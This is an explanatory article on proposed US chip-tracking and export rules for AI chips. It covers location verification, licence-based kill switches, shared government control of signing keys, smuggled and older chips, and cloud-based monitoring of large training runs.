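The bill is now part of the annual US defence bill. House Republicans released the final text on 8 December 2026, and it would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by the next day but was on track to do so within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The same package would also block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

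In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once designed computer chips as a physicist, recalls Nvidia representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions. His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

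Foster is not a neutral source, since he wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also backs the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling location verification in software "technically feasible to develop". The group also says prototypes already work on H100s. Nvidia has also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

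Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. The associations have a point about false alarms. If one chip in a thousand wrongly failed its check each month, a million chips would produce 1,000 false leads a month. Nobody yet knows the real rate, and CSET's proposed test period would be a good way to measure it.

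### Why location is not enough

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whose model it is training. A Chinese company could rent the chip over the internet. A local company could use 100,000 such chips to train a model up to Aguirre's proposed cap, and every chip would still pass its location check. The defence bill deals with rental separately by having Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

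Disabling a chip found in the wrong place requires a mechanism beyond location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats remote locking and throttling as future possibilities that would depend on new on-chip controls. Ansari describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify its location. A usage licence could have the same effect if the issuer refused to renew it for any chip that failed its location check. Licences in Petrie's firmware design last about a week, so under a similar scheme a smuggled chip would soon stop working unless its owner had saved up licences or faked the checks.

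Reuters reported that Foster's original plan would both track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence, but the Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

### Who should sign the licences?

The simplest arrangement is for one government to hold the signing key. The United States is the obvious candidate because its companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad. It could act quickly, but other countries would depend on data centres that the US government could switch off. Ansari expects many states to refuse, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI inspections, works with states' consent and cannot shut down their nuclear plants remotely. China already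 objects to much weaker measures. In July 2026 it denounced the tracking bill and the two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The manufacturer could hold the key instead. It already signs the chip's firmware, and in Aguirre's plan the company that sold the chips issues the permissions by default. But a manufacturer has little reason to switch off a good customer's chips. It must also obey its own government, which could order it to withhold licences, so a foreign buyer would gain little protection.

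FlexHEG's designers propose sharing control among several governments. A licence would need signatures from all of them, or from a majority. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* governments, any *k* of them can issue one, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it, which would shut down a chip that needs a licence to run.

| Signatures needed, out of five governments | Who can license the chips | Who can stop them by refusing |
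|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one | All five together |
| 3 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 | All five together | Any one |

Requiring unanimity would let any one government shut down everyone's chips. It would also make accidental shutdowns more likely. If each of five governments independently had a 5% chance of missing a renewal deadline, a licence that needed all five signatures would fail to renew 23% of the time, while one that needed three would fail about 0.1% of the time. A majority therefore makes more sense for routine renewals, and the governments could keep unanimity for changes to the rules.

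With only two governments, such as the United States and China, there is no such compromise. Either each can license chips alone, so neither restrains the other, or both must approve, so each can shut down the other's chips. A possible remedy is to limit the effect of a refusal. FlexHEG's designers suggest giving owners a permanent right to run small clusters. Under that rule, a hostile vote could break up large clusters but would not turn off every chip.

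Nobody has built such a system, and Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative. Its designers would have to decide which governments take part, how they protect their keys, and what happens if one of them does not answer. Firmware updates would need the same joint control as licences, because otherwise the manufacturer alone could remove the limit.

### The argument over kill switches

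China raised its own concerns about remote control in 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had backdoors. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and days later published its case against kill switches, warning that they would create security risks and damage trust in American technology.

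Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument, but the risk to trust is real. A foreign buyer cannot easily inspect an H20 for hidden circuits. If US law required an off-switch in some chips, buyers might reasonably suspect one in others. An openly documented switch that several governments control would be easier to justify than a secret one, though buyers might still prefer a chip without one.

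Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not create a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the 2025 draft prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. The draft left throttling and the remote collection of usage data to a later study. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill itself would let officials switch off chips, but a weaker one to fears about what might follow, since Foster has already announced a bill for operating licences.

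Other critics think even location tracking goes too far for what it would achieve. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that tracking does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

A licensing authority could also abuse its power at home. Ansari reports warnings that large AI companies might capture the regulator and use it to keep out competitors, and that the rules could suppress academic and open-source research. An oppressive government could use a chip registry to find its opponents' computers and cut them off. Sharing control among governments does little to protect a citizen whose own government is abusing the system, unless the other governments can see the case and refuse to cooperate.

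Accidents could be expensive even if nobody abused the system. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a fault that stopped a million chips for a day would cost their owners about $48 million in lost rent, and would probably cost the businesses that relied on the chips much more. Supporters can point out that such an outage would be over the next day, while a dangerous model can't be recalled once people have copied it. Whether the limits are worth the risk of an outage depends on how likely each event is, and neither side has good estimates.

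### Why old chips matter for years

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to become standard in frontier AI, so a manufacturer who began in December 2026 would finish between August 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a separate but similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. Other approaches could be faster.

| Approach | Estimated time | What it could cover |
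|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | About 1 year | Existing chips whose owners install the update |
| Link limits in data centres | Under 2 years | Chips in buildings that inspectors can enter |
| Separate guarantee processor | 2–4 years if it is easy to integrate | New and existing chips whose operators cooperate |
| New circuits in the chip | 3.7–7.9 years | Most chips in frontier use by then |

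All four figures are designers' estimates, and more than two years after Petrie made the one for firmware, nobody has built such a system.

The faster approaches depend on cooperation from the chips' owners. A chipmaker could encourage owners to install the firmware by refusing technical support to those who don't. That might persuade a cloud company, but it wouldn't influence people who buy smuggled chips, because they don't get official support.

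New chips with limits would quickly outnumber old ones if the industry kept growing. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a limit, unlimited chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years and a sixteenth after four. But the old chips would still exist, and if the 450,000 smuggled chips all matched an H100, worked together and reached 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 64 days. In practice they belong to many buyers and include several models, so nobody could easily assemble such a cluster, though a government that controlled the buyers might come closest.

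More efficient training would also make the old chips more useful. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,400 of the same chips after 3.7 years and about 70 after 7.9. Efficiency may not grow that steadily for so long, and old chips wear out. Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours is about one per chip every 5.7 years, though technicians can repair some of the failures. Even so, a register of old chips would need to accompany a limit in new ones, and it would need to start well before the new chips arrived.

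Governments also have limited time to impose such a requirement. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the most advanced production. A rule that binds these companies covers nearly every leading AI chip, but it would not cover a chip that a Chinese company designed and made in China. Experts whom Ansari cites disagree about how soon such chips will catch up. Some think China is years or even decades from self-sufficiency, while others see its newest chips approaching recent Western designs.

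Strict controls could shorten that time. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules lead the rival country to develop its own technology sooner, while very loose ones allow steady evasion. An off-switch under American control would probably have a similar effect to strict rules, since it would give every foreign buyer another reason to want a chip made in their own country.

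### Rules that don't need new hardware

Cloud companies can already do much of what an off-switch is meant to do. They know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for this use, and they can close an account. A regulator could also require them to check who their customers are, as the 2023 US executive order did for foreign customers.

Counting chip-hours would be enough to spot a large training run. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. The provider could warn the regulator when a customer passed half that many chip-days, without looking at the customer's code or data.

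A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the run among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which someone disguises the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Providers would notice only if they shared their records, which competitors may be reluctant to do. Cloud rules also don't cover companies that own their chips or customers who move to a country without such rules.

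Inspectors can visit companies that own their chips. A basic inspection needs no new technology, and inspectors can follow up on suspicious power use or on heat that satellites detect from an undeclared building. But 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, so a monthly visit could miss an entire run unless the inspectors also had reliable records of what the chips had done. The most thorough audits that researchers have proposed include surprise visits, hardware attestation and taking sample chips apart, but the same researchers say these audits are not yet feasible.

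Governments can also decide who gets the chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales to data centres run by third parties in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Such a rule can take effect much sooner than a new chip design, but it gives governments little control over a chip after it is sold.

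These rules probably make an on-chip limit unnecessary for a company that rents its chips in a country with working courts, because the cloud provider can cut off the company and the regulator can fine the provider. A state that runs its own data centres has no outside provider to cut it off. Hardware limits could add the most there, but only if the state had agreed to use chips that other governments could help to switch off.
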